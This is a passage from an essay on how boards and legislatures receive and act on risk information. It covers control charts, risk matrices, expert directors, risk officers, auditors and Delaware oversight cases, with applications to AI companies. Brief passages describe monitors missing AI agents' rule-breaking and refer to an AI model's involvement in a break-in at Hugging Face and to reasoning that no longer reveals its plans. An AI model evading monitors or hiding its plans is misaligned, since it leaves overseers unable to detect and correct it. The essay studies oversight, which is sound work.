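In 2017 the NHS began Making Data Count, a programme that teaches board members about control charts in 90 minutes and gives longer training to the staff who prepare the papers. Trainers use the hospital's own data. Riley and colleagues reported that, among 61 boards, the share with at least six control charts in their papers rose from 28 percent before the training to 85 percent six to twelve months afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and Riley worked for the NHS body responsible for the programme.

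*Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) compared ten hospitals that had received the training with ten similar ones that had not. Control charts rose from 7 to 21 percent of all charts in the trained hospitals' board papers, and from 0.6 to 1.2 percent in the others. The average difference between the two groups was 17 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 27). This looks like a large effect for such a short course, though the results varied a lot. One trained hospital went from no control charts to 72 percent, while two still had none.

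A randomised trial then appeared to contradict this. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, randomly assigned 16 hospitals to immediate training or a waiting list, and one dropped out. The share of quality and safety charts that were control charts rose by 30 percentage points in the seven trained hospitals and by 29 in the eight still waiting. After adjusting for differences between the hospitals at the start, the difference was 9 points in favour of training, with a confidence interval from −34 to 52.

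The trial therefore neither showed an effect nor ruled one out. The earlier study had found a difference of 18 points on the same measure, which is well within the trial's interval. The trial was also less precise than planned. Its designers had assumed a correlation of 0.9 between a hospital's share of control charts before the training and its share afterwards, but in the published figures the correlation is only about 0.4 (counting hospitals with no charts as zero). One hospital on the waiting list, for example, went from no quality and safety charts to eight, of which seven were control charts.

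The comparison hospitals had also changed between the two studies. Schmidtke and colleagues think control charts were spreading throughout the health service. By the end of 2023, the programme had trained more than 169 trusts, and anyone could copy their published papers. Three of the eight hospitals still waiting for training already used the programme's icons. If untrained hospitals were learning from trained ones, a trial could no longer detect the full benefit of the course.

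The hospitals in the earlier study had chosen to take part in the training, and a few already used many control charts, so they may have been keener to improve than other hospitals. The training probably helped early on, but the two studies don't show how much.

Neither study measured whether boards made better decisions. All 33 trainees who gave feedback in the trial believed the course would improve their hospital's performance. Directors whom an evaluator interviewed for Riley and colleagues said they were shocked when they saw their own figures in the new form, and that they now wasted less time on red ratings that meant nothing. One said that after seeing violence against staff rise, the board needed to ask each division what it was doing about it, and didn't need more data. That is the reaction one would hope for, but the evaluator interviewed only seven people, from four boards.

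Many charts also reached the boards with little help interpreting them. In the trial, the researchers found 131 text boxes explaining charts. About a quarter gave a reason for the variation, and about a quarter suggested what to do.

### Icons and explanations

The programme's icons condense each control chart into two symbols, one for whether performance is changing and one for whether it reliably meets its target. They make the board pack shorter, but readers may not understand them. In *Communicating evidence in icons and summary formats for policymakers*, Brick and Freeman (2021) tested symbols that British organisations use to summarise evidence about public policies. They recruited 252 members of the public and 452 regular users of these organisations' material, though about half the regular users did not finish the survey. Fewer than half the participants understood many of the symbols,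 and the regular users did about as well as the public.

This was a harsh test, because the participants saw the symbols without labels. But the organisations had put a lot of work into their symbols, some with professional designers, and had never tested them on a large group. A chair could run a simple version of the test by asking three directors separately what the icons on a page mean.

*Board level "Picture-Understanding-Action"*, by Martin, Flynn and colleagues, describes three health boards in Ireland where staff added a short written explanation to each measure. One board received the background, an assessment and a recommendation each time. All three also used a sheet of prompts for discussing the figures. In the first project, an observer recorded whether directors only received the information, discussed it, made a decision or asked for action. This is a useful way to measure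 scrutiny, and it sometimes showed more discussion even when no decision followed. The boards also received training and moved quality to the start of their agendas, so it is impossible to tell how much the explanations contributed.

### Risk matrices

A control chart covers one measure at a time. To compare different risks, many companies give their boards a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity. Managers place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or score indicates how much attention the risk deserves. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that these grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

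Suppose a company's managers score each risk from 1 to 3 for probability and from 1 to 3 for loss, then multiply the two scores (the numbers in this example are invented). A yearly probability below 10 percent scores 1, one from 10 to 50 percent scores 2, and anything higher scores 3. A loss below $1m scores 1, one from $1m to $10m scores 2, and anything larger scores 3.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
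|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot promises customers refunds they are not owed | 12% | $1.2m | 2 × 2 = 4 | $144,000 |
| An AI agent destroys the main customer database | 9% | $100m | 1 × 3 = 3 | $9m |

The chatbot gets the higher score, although the expected loss from the database is more than 60 times as large. The small difference between 9 and 12 percent moves the chatbot into a higher band. The top band for losses has no upper limit, so a loss of $100m scores the same as one of $11m.

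Adding more bands would reduce the problem but not remove it. Cox found that matrices work worst when the more probable risks are also the less severe ones, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many companies' risks follow this pattern, since small mistakes happen far more often than disasters. Some companies compensate by marking every catastrophic risk red, which helps unless half the grid ends up red.

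In two online studies with a total of 2,699 people, Holly Sutherland and colleagues (2022) found that a matrix did not always help people understand risks better than a written description did. People understood the matrix better when its labels made clear that each band was many times larger than the one before. The expected loss in the last column of the table above takes up no more space than a score, but to provide it, managers must commit to estimates that may be rough. Even a correct ranking of risks by size would not show how far scrutiny could reduce each one.

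### The Columbia slide

A poor format can hide a warning even from technically trained readers. When the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away and struck its left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers assessed the possible damage and presented their results to NASA in slides.

The heading of one slide suggested that the test data were reassuring because the method tended to overestimate damage. A line at the bottom gave the foam's estimated size as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the pieces in the tests. The foam was 640 times as large as anything the engineers had test data for, so they could learn very little from the tests about what it had done to the wing. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

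In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board included a critique of the slide written by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of information. Tufte noted that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times without giving the word a consistent meaning. The board thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that the astronauts' lives were at risk.

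The slide was only one of many problems. Foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue, and they did not pursue engineers' requests for photographs of the wing. Nobody can know whether a clearer slide would have changed their minds. But if its heading had been "The foam was 640 times larger than anything we have tested", someone with no engineering training would have known what to ask next.

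AI safety tests can leave a similar gap. A developer might test an agent on tasks that take two hours and then let customers use it for tasks that take three days. The test results may be accurate but reveal little about how the agent behaves on the third day. A board paper should therefore state how far the planned use goes beyond the tests, preferably before it gives the results.

### Words and numbers for probability

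In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the report, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official told him he had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

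Putting numbers beside probability words helps readers more than defining the words elsewhere. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent. The volunteers' estimates were much lower, even when they could look up the definitions. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". A later study by Budescu and colleagues found the same in 24 countries.

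The psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found in 1990 that most people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to express them in words. One reason may be that words are safer for the speaker. A manager who puts the chance of an accident at 5 percent may have to explain the figure afterwards, but will never be wrong in calling the accident "possible".

Readers can take a single number to be more certain than it is, particularly for AI risks on which experts disagree widely. It is more honest to give a range, such as "5 to 20 percent", as long as the paper explains where the range comes from. Brick and Freeman cite research showing that admitting uncertainty does not necessarily reduce readers' trust, although managers sometimes worry that it will make them look incompetent.

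### Short papers in place of slides

Some organisations have replaced slides with prose. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote in a letter to shareholders published in 2018 that the company's managers write memos of up to six pages, which everyone reads in silence at the start of a meeting. The argument is that full sentences force a writer to explain how one point leads to another, while bullet points can hide gaps, and that reading together ensures everyone has read the paper. Both arguments make sense, but Amazon's success is hardly evidence for them, since plenty of successful companies use slides. Controlled comparisons of memos and slides in real board meetings are hard to find.

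Another short format is a one-page table of main findings. In 2010 Sarah Rosenbaum, Claire Glenton and Andrew Oxman reported two small trials of adding one to a long medical review. In one trial, 93 percent of readers with the table correctly answered a question about patients' risk, compared with 44 percent of those without it. Readers with the table also found key information in an average of 90 seconds, compared with four minutes for the others. The readers were mostly health professionals, so directors might do worse, but such a table seems at least as necessary in a board pack of several hundred pages as in a medical review.

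In a 2012 experiment by Penelope Beynon and colleagues, a policy brief helped readers who had no opinion on the subject to form one that fitted the evidence, but it had little effect on readers who already had an opinion. A short paper may likewise have little effect on directors who have already decided that a subject is unimportant.

### A one-page briefing on an AI risk

In the briefing below, a company's monitors are missing more of its AI agents' rule-breaking, a risk that is neither salient nor legible. The company and its figures are invented. The last column shows how much each way of presenting the information has been tested.

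| Part | Text for the board | Has anyone tested this? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Our monitors miss more rule-breaking by our AI agents than they did in April. It is likely (60 to 80 percent) that they will miss even more after we install a new model in March. | Partly. Volunteers understood probabilities better when words and numbers appeared together. |
| Evidence | Staff planted 200 violations in April, and the monitors caught 180 (90 percent). In October they caught 152 of 200 (76 percent), a larger fall than chance would normally produce. Recorded incidents stayed at about 14 a month, within the usual limits. At October's detection rate, that suggests about 18 real incidents a month, compared with 16 in April. | Partly. Schmidtke and colleagues found that control limits help people spot unusual figures, but help less with deciding what to do. |
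| What we did not test | Staff planted only violations they could think of. They did not test agents working in groups. The longest test lasted two hours, but our agents now work for up to three days without review. | No, though people in Brick and Freeman's survey particularly wanted to know how good the evidence was. |
| What would change our assessment | If the monitors catch at least 88 percent of planted violations in January, we will treat October's result as a temporary problem. If they catch less than 65 percent, we will recommend suspending the agents' access to customer accounts. | No. |
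| Decision for the board | Should agents keep their access to customer accounts until we have January's results? | Barely. One of the Irish boards received recommendations with its charts, but Martin and colleagues had no comparison group. |

Managers have the most reason to leave out the part on what they did not test, because it exposes the weaknesses of their work. But a director needs no technical knowledge to notice that this part is missing or is only one vague sentence. She can also check in January whether the managers kept to the thresholds they had set.

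The page as a whole would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give one group of directors this briefing and another group a RAG report based on the same facts, each placed among papers on ten other subjects. They could then compare which subjects each group chose to discuss and whether anyone asked about the three-day tasks.

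## Does adding experts or specialist staff help?

A well-designed briefing still leaves directors dependent on whoever wrote it. If managers say their planted violations were a fair test of the company's monitors, a board without technical members can't easily tell whether they are right. The board could add an expert member, employ its own specialists or have outside experts report to it. Much of the evidence on these arrangements comes from banks, because they publish who sits on their boards and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested hundreds of banks at once.

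### Financial experts on bank boards

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. Many reformers had argued after the crisis that bank directors had not understood finance well enough.

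An early draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* (2010), covered between 193 and 322 banks and similar firms a year, each with more than $1bn in assets. On average, 22 percent of independent directors were financial experts in 2003 and 27 percent in 2008, and more than a fifth of the firms had none. Shares across the sample lost an average of 40 percent during 2007 and 2008, and about 5 percent more where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher. After the researchers allowed for differences such as each bank's property lending, the link held only among the larger half of the banks.

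The draft defined experts broadly enough to include business professors and other companies' finance directors, and only 12 percent of the experts were commercial bankers. Fernandes and Fich (2009) found the opposite in 398 American banks, where outside directors' financial experience was associated with better share returns and fewer failures. Minton and colleagues suspect the results differ because the two studies used different banks, controls and measures of expertise.

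A stricter definition of expertise doesn't seem to reverse the result, though. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*, counted only current and former executives of banks and insurers. Banks with more of these executives on their boards still had worse returns, and the link was statistically significant in four of the six models. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, linked expertise at 200 German cooperative banks to more risk but not to better performance.

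None of these studies assigned directors to banks at random, and a bank that wants to take risks may recruit directors who are comfortable with them. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve risky plans, but that rules out only one way the choice of directors could explain the results. The banks might have done worse without their experts. The evidence gives little support to the idea that financial experts make a bank safer, but it doesn't establish that they make it more dangerous.

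### When experts see the attraction of a risk

Experts could increase risk because they understand who will pay for the losses. Suppose a bank has $90m of deposits, on which it pays no interest, and $10m of its shareholders' money. It can make either safe or risky loans. If it fails, a public insurance scheme repays the depositors whatever the bank cannot.

| | Value of the loans | Left for shareholders | Paid by the insurer |
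|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $102m | $12m | $0 |
| Risky loans, if they do well (50% chance) | $120m | $30m | $0 |
| Risky loans, if they do badly (50% chance) | $80m | $0 | $10m |
| Risky loans, on average | $100m | $15m | $5m |

The risky loans are worth $2m less on average, but they leave shareholders $3m better off because the insurer bears part of the loss. A director who works for the shareholders and understands this will prefer the risky loans, while one who doesn't understand it may turn them down out of caution. This would fit another finding in the draft by Minton and colleagues, that shares in banks with more experts had done better in 2006, before the crisis.

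AI developers may be in a similar position, because a model could do more damage to outsiders than the company could pay for. An AI researcher on the board would understand the danger better than a retired general, but might still approve releasing the model if the directors' duty is to shareholders. OpenAI's directors have to put its mission first in safety decisions, so expertise could be more useful to the public there than at a bank. This is an inference, since nobody has run a comparable study of AI companies.

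### One specialist among generalists

Many companies have recently appointed directors for a single subject, such as cybersecurity, climate or AI. Shapira and colleagues warn that the other directors may then stop asking questions about that subject. Directors with too much to read doubt their grasp of technical subjects, and they tend to overvalue the opinion of a colleague who seems to know more. A board could then examine AI less carefully after appointing an AI expert, because one director would be examining it instead of ten.

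Board members may defer too much to a specialist, but experiments on hidden profiles suggest the opposite danger, that groups neglect what only one member knows. The same board could do both, accepting the specialist's reassurance without question but ignoring a warning that would delay a profitable product. A chair could guard against deference by having the generalists write down their questions before the specialist speaks, though tests of this on real boards are hard to find.

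Shapira and colleagues also expect specialists to be worse at deciding which subjects need the most attention. A cybersecurity director will understand a software flaw but may find it harder than a former chief executive would to weigh that flaw against product safety or long-term strategy. Their argument draws partly on *Specialist Directors*, which Shapira wrote with Yaron Nili, so the two sources are not independent. It is plausible, but it rests on interviews, surveys and reasoning, not on measurements of how specialists rank risks.

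Even an excellent specialist can do harm by drawing attention to the wrong subject. In the ten-hour example, the best split of time without a specialist leaves an expected loss of $5.2m. A specialist who makes each hour on the larger risk, B, twice as effective lowers the best achievable loss to about $2.8m. One who does the same for A lowers it only to $4.7m, and if the specialist's enthusiasm leads the board to spend eight of the ten hours on A, the expected loss rises to $8.2m. Boards that recruit for whatever is in the news could easily end up with a specialist in A, although BP's retired nuclear admiral did have experience of hazardous equipment.

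Boards can also hire consultants for a single project, but according to Shapira and colleagues, nobody on the board is responsible for the subject once the contract ends. Courts rarely hold these consultants accountable for failures they missed.

### Risk officers with real power

Staff can work on a subject every day, whereas even an expert director sees the company only a few times a year. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built a yearly index of the strength of risk management at 72 American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. Together, these companies held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the index's six parts cover whether the bank had a chief risk officer (the executive in charge of managing risk across the whole bank), whether that person had executive rank, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and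 how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent member of the board committee responsible for risk had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than average.

The average bank's shares lost 4.7 percent on their worst 5 percent of days. When a bank's risk management index was one standard deviation higher the year before, the loss was about 4.4 percent in one model and 4.1 percent in another that compared each bank with itself over time. Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

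A cautious bank may both avoid risks and pay its risk officer well, even if the officer has no effect on risk. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in culture, but not the effect of new caution that leads a bank to sell risky assets and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes probably could not explain the whole result, though they admit the two explanations are very hard to separate.

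Their data also suggest that culture matters a great deal. The banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Banks with more finance professionals on the board also tended to have weaker risk management. Ellul and Yerramilli interpret this as a sign that boards treat expert directors and strong risk staff as substitutes. If so, a company that adds an AI expert to its board might feel less need to pay for an independent safety team.

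### Seven banks

A powerful risk officer may still be unable to warn directors if every message goes through the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 than other banks, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse.

This finding, often cited as evidence for independent reporting lines, is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The full sample had 372 banks, but the researchers collected data on reporting lines for only 85 of the larger ones. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six, so one unusual bank could shift either group's average considerably. As with the strength of risk management, the result may have another explanation, because a board that insists on hearing from its risk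 officer may also be more careful in other ways.

Other results from the same study give reason to be wary of formal solutions. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no detectable difference. Having a risk committee did not help either, though banks did better when the committee met more often.

### When the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides a better test of cause and effect because it forced some banks to make changes. It required listed banks with at least $10bn in assets to have a board risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member experienced in managing risk. Those with at least $50bn also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the committee and the chief executive.

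*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above the $10bn threshold with banks just below it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) gives the results of a later version using data up to 2018. Of 120 statistical models, 3 percent showed significantly lower risk after the change, 14 percent significantly higher risk, and the rest no significant effect.

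Risk fell at banks generally after Dodd-Frank, so the law as a whole may have worked. But banks that had to create a committee or appoint a risk officer do not seem to have become safer because of that requirement. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have seen it as a nuisance, or appointed people who could not catch serious problems. They also cite research in which banks that hired a chief risk officer went on to take more risk, perhaps because having one made other managers feel entitled to take more.

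These findings are compatible with those of Ellul and Yerramilli, who mostly measured how much status the risk officer had. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured only whether the bank had a committee and a risk officer, because they couldn't tell from public documents whether the members understood risk or the officer really reported to the board. Perhaps status and access to the board matter, and the law did too little to secure them. Or banks may have strong risk management mostly because they are already cautious, in which case a law about job titles wouldn't help much. The two explanations have very different implications for AI companies, and we can't tell from the bank studies which is right.

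### The Office of Technology Assessment

Voters choose a legislature's members, so it cannot appoint an expert member and has to rely on staff and outside advice. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely effects of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. Committee chairs requested most of its studies, and panels of specialists and interested groups advised on each one. The reports set out options without recommending any. OTA published about 750 reports in 23 years.

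The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, describes how specialist staff helped Congress in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023). During debates on the Clean Air Act, staff at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote a report on air pollution and used models to help two committees understand what different provisions would do. This is close to the ideal for a lay body, because the committees got technical help from people who worked for them and had nothing to sell.

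Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. A new Republican majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and OTA was easy to cut because it was small, with about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22m. Critics said its studies duplicated other agencies' work and often took 18 months or more, too long for many votes. Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, partly because it had published a paper in 1984 doubting that President Reagan's missile defence plan could work. Experts who depend on overseers for their budget can lose it by telling them something unwelcome, even if they are fully independent of the organisations being overseen.

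Supporters of reviving OTA argue that Congress now faces more technical questions with fewer people to answer them. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $6m to restart OTA, but Congress did not provide the money. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, which had studied the question for Congress, recommended strengthening Congress's existing agencies instead. That would avoid duplication, and an established agency is harder to abolish than a new one. An 18-month study of frontier AI would describe models that developers had since replaced, so a revived OTA would need to work faster.

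Bringing back OTA would not necessarily change which risks Congress examines. Its director and governing board could start studies themselves, but most requests came from committee chairs, who face the same pressures as other politicians. An office that mainly responds to requests will do little about a risk that no chair has asked about. To correct misallocated scrutiny, it would need enough time and money to study some subjects that no one has requested.

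### Congress's remaining experts

GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions and writes background reports, took over some of OTA's work. Both shrank along with the committees they serve, according to the Brennan Center for Justice:

| Staff | Change |
|---|---|
| GAO | Down nearly 35% from 1994 to 2015 |
| CRS | Down more than 27% from 1994 to 2015, to 609 people |
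| House science committee | Down nearly 45% from 1994 to 2016 |
| GAO's science and technology team | Up from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023 |

GAO's science and technology team is now larger than OTA was when it closed, but it also supports audits of science programmes, so it spends only part of its time assessing technology. It produced 46 technology assessments and short explainers between 2019 and 2022. CRS used to lend its experts to congressional committees but had stopped by 2023.

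Congressional staff seem to want more of this kind of help. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81 percent of senior staff said access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. Even the most partisan staff trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics.

It is harder to show that expertise changes what committees do. One study cited by the Brennan Center found that bills containing the language of research were 2.2 times as likely as others to get through committee. Jesse Crosson and colleagues found in 2020 that members of Congress with more experienced legislative staff were more effective at advancing their bills. But a serious bill with wide support may attract both careful drafting and votes, and effective members may more easily keep experienced staff. Success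 in passing bills also doesn't show that members are better at finding neglected risks.

The Brennan Center's own example of a costly mistake is ambiguous evidence for adding experts. Between 2005 and 2011 Congress spent nearly $1bn on a "virtual fence" of cameras, radars and sensors along the Mexican border, which never worked properly. The center says that Congress relied on assurances from Boeing, the contractor, and that evidence of technical problems apparently never came up in oversight. But GAO auditors testified about delays and software problems at a House hearing in October 2007, and the project continued for more than three years afterward. Congress already had competent experts warning it in public, so it is not obvious that more would have helped unless somebody had to act on what they said.

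### Who hires the auditor?

Overseers can also require outside experts to inspect a company. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the inspectors. Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the client. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. For these factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements.

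Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. Under the new one, they were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Judging whether an AI model is safe is also harder and vaguer than measuring smoke, so a friendly auditor has more room to be generous. But the experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the bank studies, because it assigned factories to the new system at random.

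### Experts at AI developers

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed a different arrangement in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. They don't run the safety tests themselves. They could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and offer employees somewhere to take concerns. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers may win the auditors over, and that the auditors may not be skilled enough to find the problems.

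OpenAI's monitors had not run on the evaluations involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. An internal auditor with a list of evaluations and access to the monitoring records could have discovered this without being a leading AI researcher. Noticing that a model's written reasoning no longer reveals its plans would take much more skill. Internal audit therefore seems better suited to checking that safeguards are in place than to discovering that they have stopped working, unless the auditors can commission their own tests.

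Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

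| Arrangement | Who chooses the experts? | Who sets their questions? | Whom do they tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert directors | Usually the existing board, with shareholders' approval | The directors | The rest of the board |
| Schuett's internal auditors | The company, ideally with the board choosing their head | The auditors, under a plan the board approves | The board |
| Safety teams under the Accord | Managers | Managers, within any agreed standards | Managers, unless they also have access to the board |
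| Outside auditors under the Accord | The company | The contract and any agreed standards | The company, unless the contract requires more |
| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Mainly the regulator | The regulator |

The entries for the Accord are provisional, because minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may therefore agree on the scope of their work with the companies that pay them, which was the problem in Gujarat. Companies could reduce this risk by having the board hire the auditors and receive their full report. American law already requires a committee of independent directors to appoint and oversee the auditor for financial audits of listed companies.

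The safety teams could turn out like the risk officers that Dodd-Frank required. A developer can meet the deadline by giving existing staff new titles. To tell whether anything has changed, directors could ask whether the team can stop a training run, whether its head can speak to the board without the chief executive present, and how its most senior member's pay compares with that of the people building the models.

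The other two proposals put less emphasis on experts inside the company. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. Approval before release, like the briefings to OpenAI's committee, may come too late for dangers that arise during training. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might notice such dangers earlier because they would already be inside the company. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

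Experts who work inside a company can lose their independence from it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners at the largest banks, and in 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor, why the examiners had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim found that they depended on the banks for information and often deferred to them. AI evaluators would face the same pressure, and might also hope for a much better-paid job with the developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, limits how long they normally stay at one site. A similar rule would help AI evaluators stay independent, but they would lose some of their knowledge of the company's systems each time they moved.

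## When do warnings reach overseers, and when do they act?

An expert inside a company may notice a danger that the board never hears about. The expert has to recognise it as serious and tell a manager, the manager has to pass it on, and the directors have to understand it and act on it. If each of these five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time (an invented figure), only about a third of warnings lead to action.

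Some warnings never reach overseers, and others reach them but don't lead to action. At the Pike River mine, workers recorded explosive levels of methane, but the directors never saw the workers' reports. Congress was funding a virtual fence on the Mexican border when auditors described its faults at a public hearing, but the project continued for three more years. A stricter duty to report might have helped at the mine, but not with the fence, because auditors had already reported its faults.

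### The duty of oversight

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide when shareholders can hold directors responsible for missing a warning. The modern rule comes from a case in which shareholders sued the directors of Caremark, a health care company, for failing to prevent employees' alleged violations of federal and state laws. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that important information reaches them in time.

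In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule that directors must set up a system for reporting and control and must not knowingly neglect it. In particular, they must not ignore a red flag, a specific sign of serious trouble that should prompt an overseer to act. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that senior managers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags upward.

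Directors break the rule only if they act in bad faith, and even gross negligence is not enough. Allen called a claim that directors broke it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win.

The claim belongs to the company, so the directors would normally decide whether to sue. To sue without their consent, shareholders must show that too many directors could not decide impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Judges rule on this before any trial and resolve doubts about the facts in the shareholders' favor. The rulings on Blue Bell and Boeing therefore describe what shareholders alleged, based mostly on company records, and no trial has tested those allegations.

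### Blue Bell's missing reports

Blue Bell, a Texas company, makes almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 it recalled all its products because of listeria, a bacterium that can contaminate food. Three people died, and the company laid off more than a third of its workforce. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Strine compared what managers had known with what the board's minutes recorded.

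| Date | What managers knew | What the minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Five positive listeria tests in 2013, and two more results from the Oklahoma plant on 20 and 24 January | Nothing about listeria at the meeting on 29 January |
| April 2014 | More positive tests in Oklahoma, and other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations, and a good report from an environmental agency |
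| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, ten in all that year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| Mid-February 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria at the meeting on 19 February |
| 25 February 2015 | A limited recall had begun two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem |

The directors argued that the company had sanitation manuals, outside audits and regular government inspections, and that managers kept the board informed about operations. A lower court agreed, reasoning that the shareholder's real complaint was that the controls had worked badly. The Supreme Court disagreed, because these controls operated below the board. The directors had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to send them the test results. Managers had told them about the good audit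 without mentioning the failed tests.

A board with no microbiologists could have corrected much of this by asking for the number of positive tests each quarter. Directors need no expertise to see that the number has risen, though they would need some help to judge whether it is high. Minutes leave things out, so the directors may have heard more than the table suggests, but such omissions would not easily explain the lack of any regular report.

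### Boeing after the first crash

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) found a similar gap at a much larger company. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes after obtaining more than 630,000 pages of documents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* reports that the documents showed no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, although several airlines had such a committee. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Employees had no channel for taking safety concerns to the directors, and managers' occasional reports contained only favourable or strategic information. Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* notes that some directors' emails suggested they knew the board should have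 had a way to receive safety information.

The first crash, in October 2018, was in the news, so the directors could not have missed it. Yet the records suggest that they did not ask management about it and received nothing until about a week later. Attendance at a board call on 23 November was optional. The audit committee discussed the crash in parts of five-minute slots, covering its effects on suppliers, factories and lawsuits. In February 2019, the board put off an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs. It first set aside time for aircraft safety in April, after the second crash.

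The judge, Morgan Zurn, let the case proceed because the board had no reporting system for safety and because it had failed to respond to the first crash. Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5m, created an independent safety committee, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chair and chief executive.

### The second Boeing case

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, leaving eight people with minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed the panel's four bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes their theory that a company should face stiffer liability if it fails, reforms and fails again.

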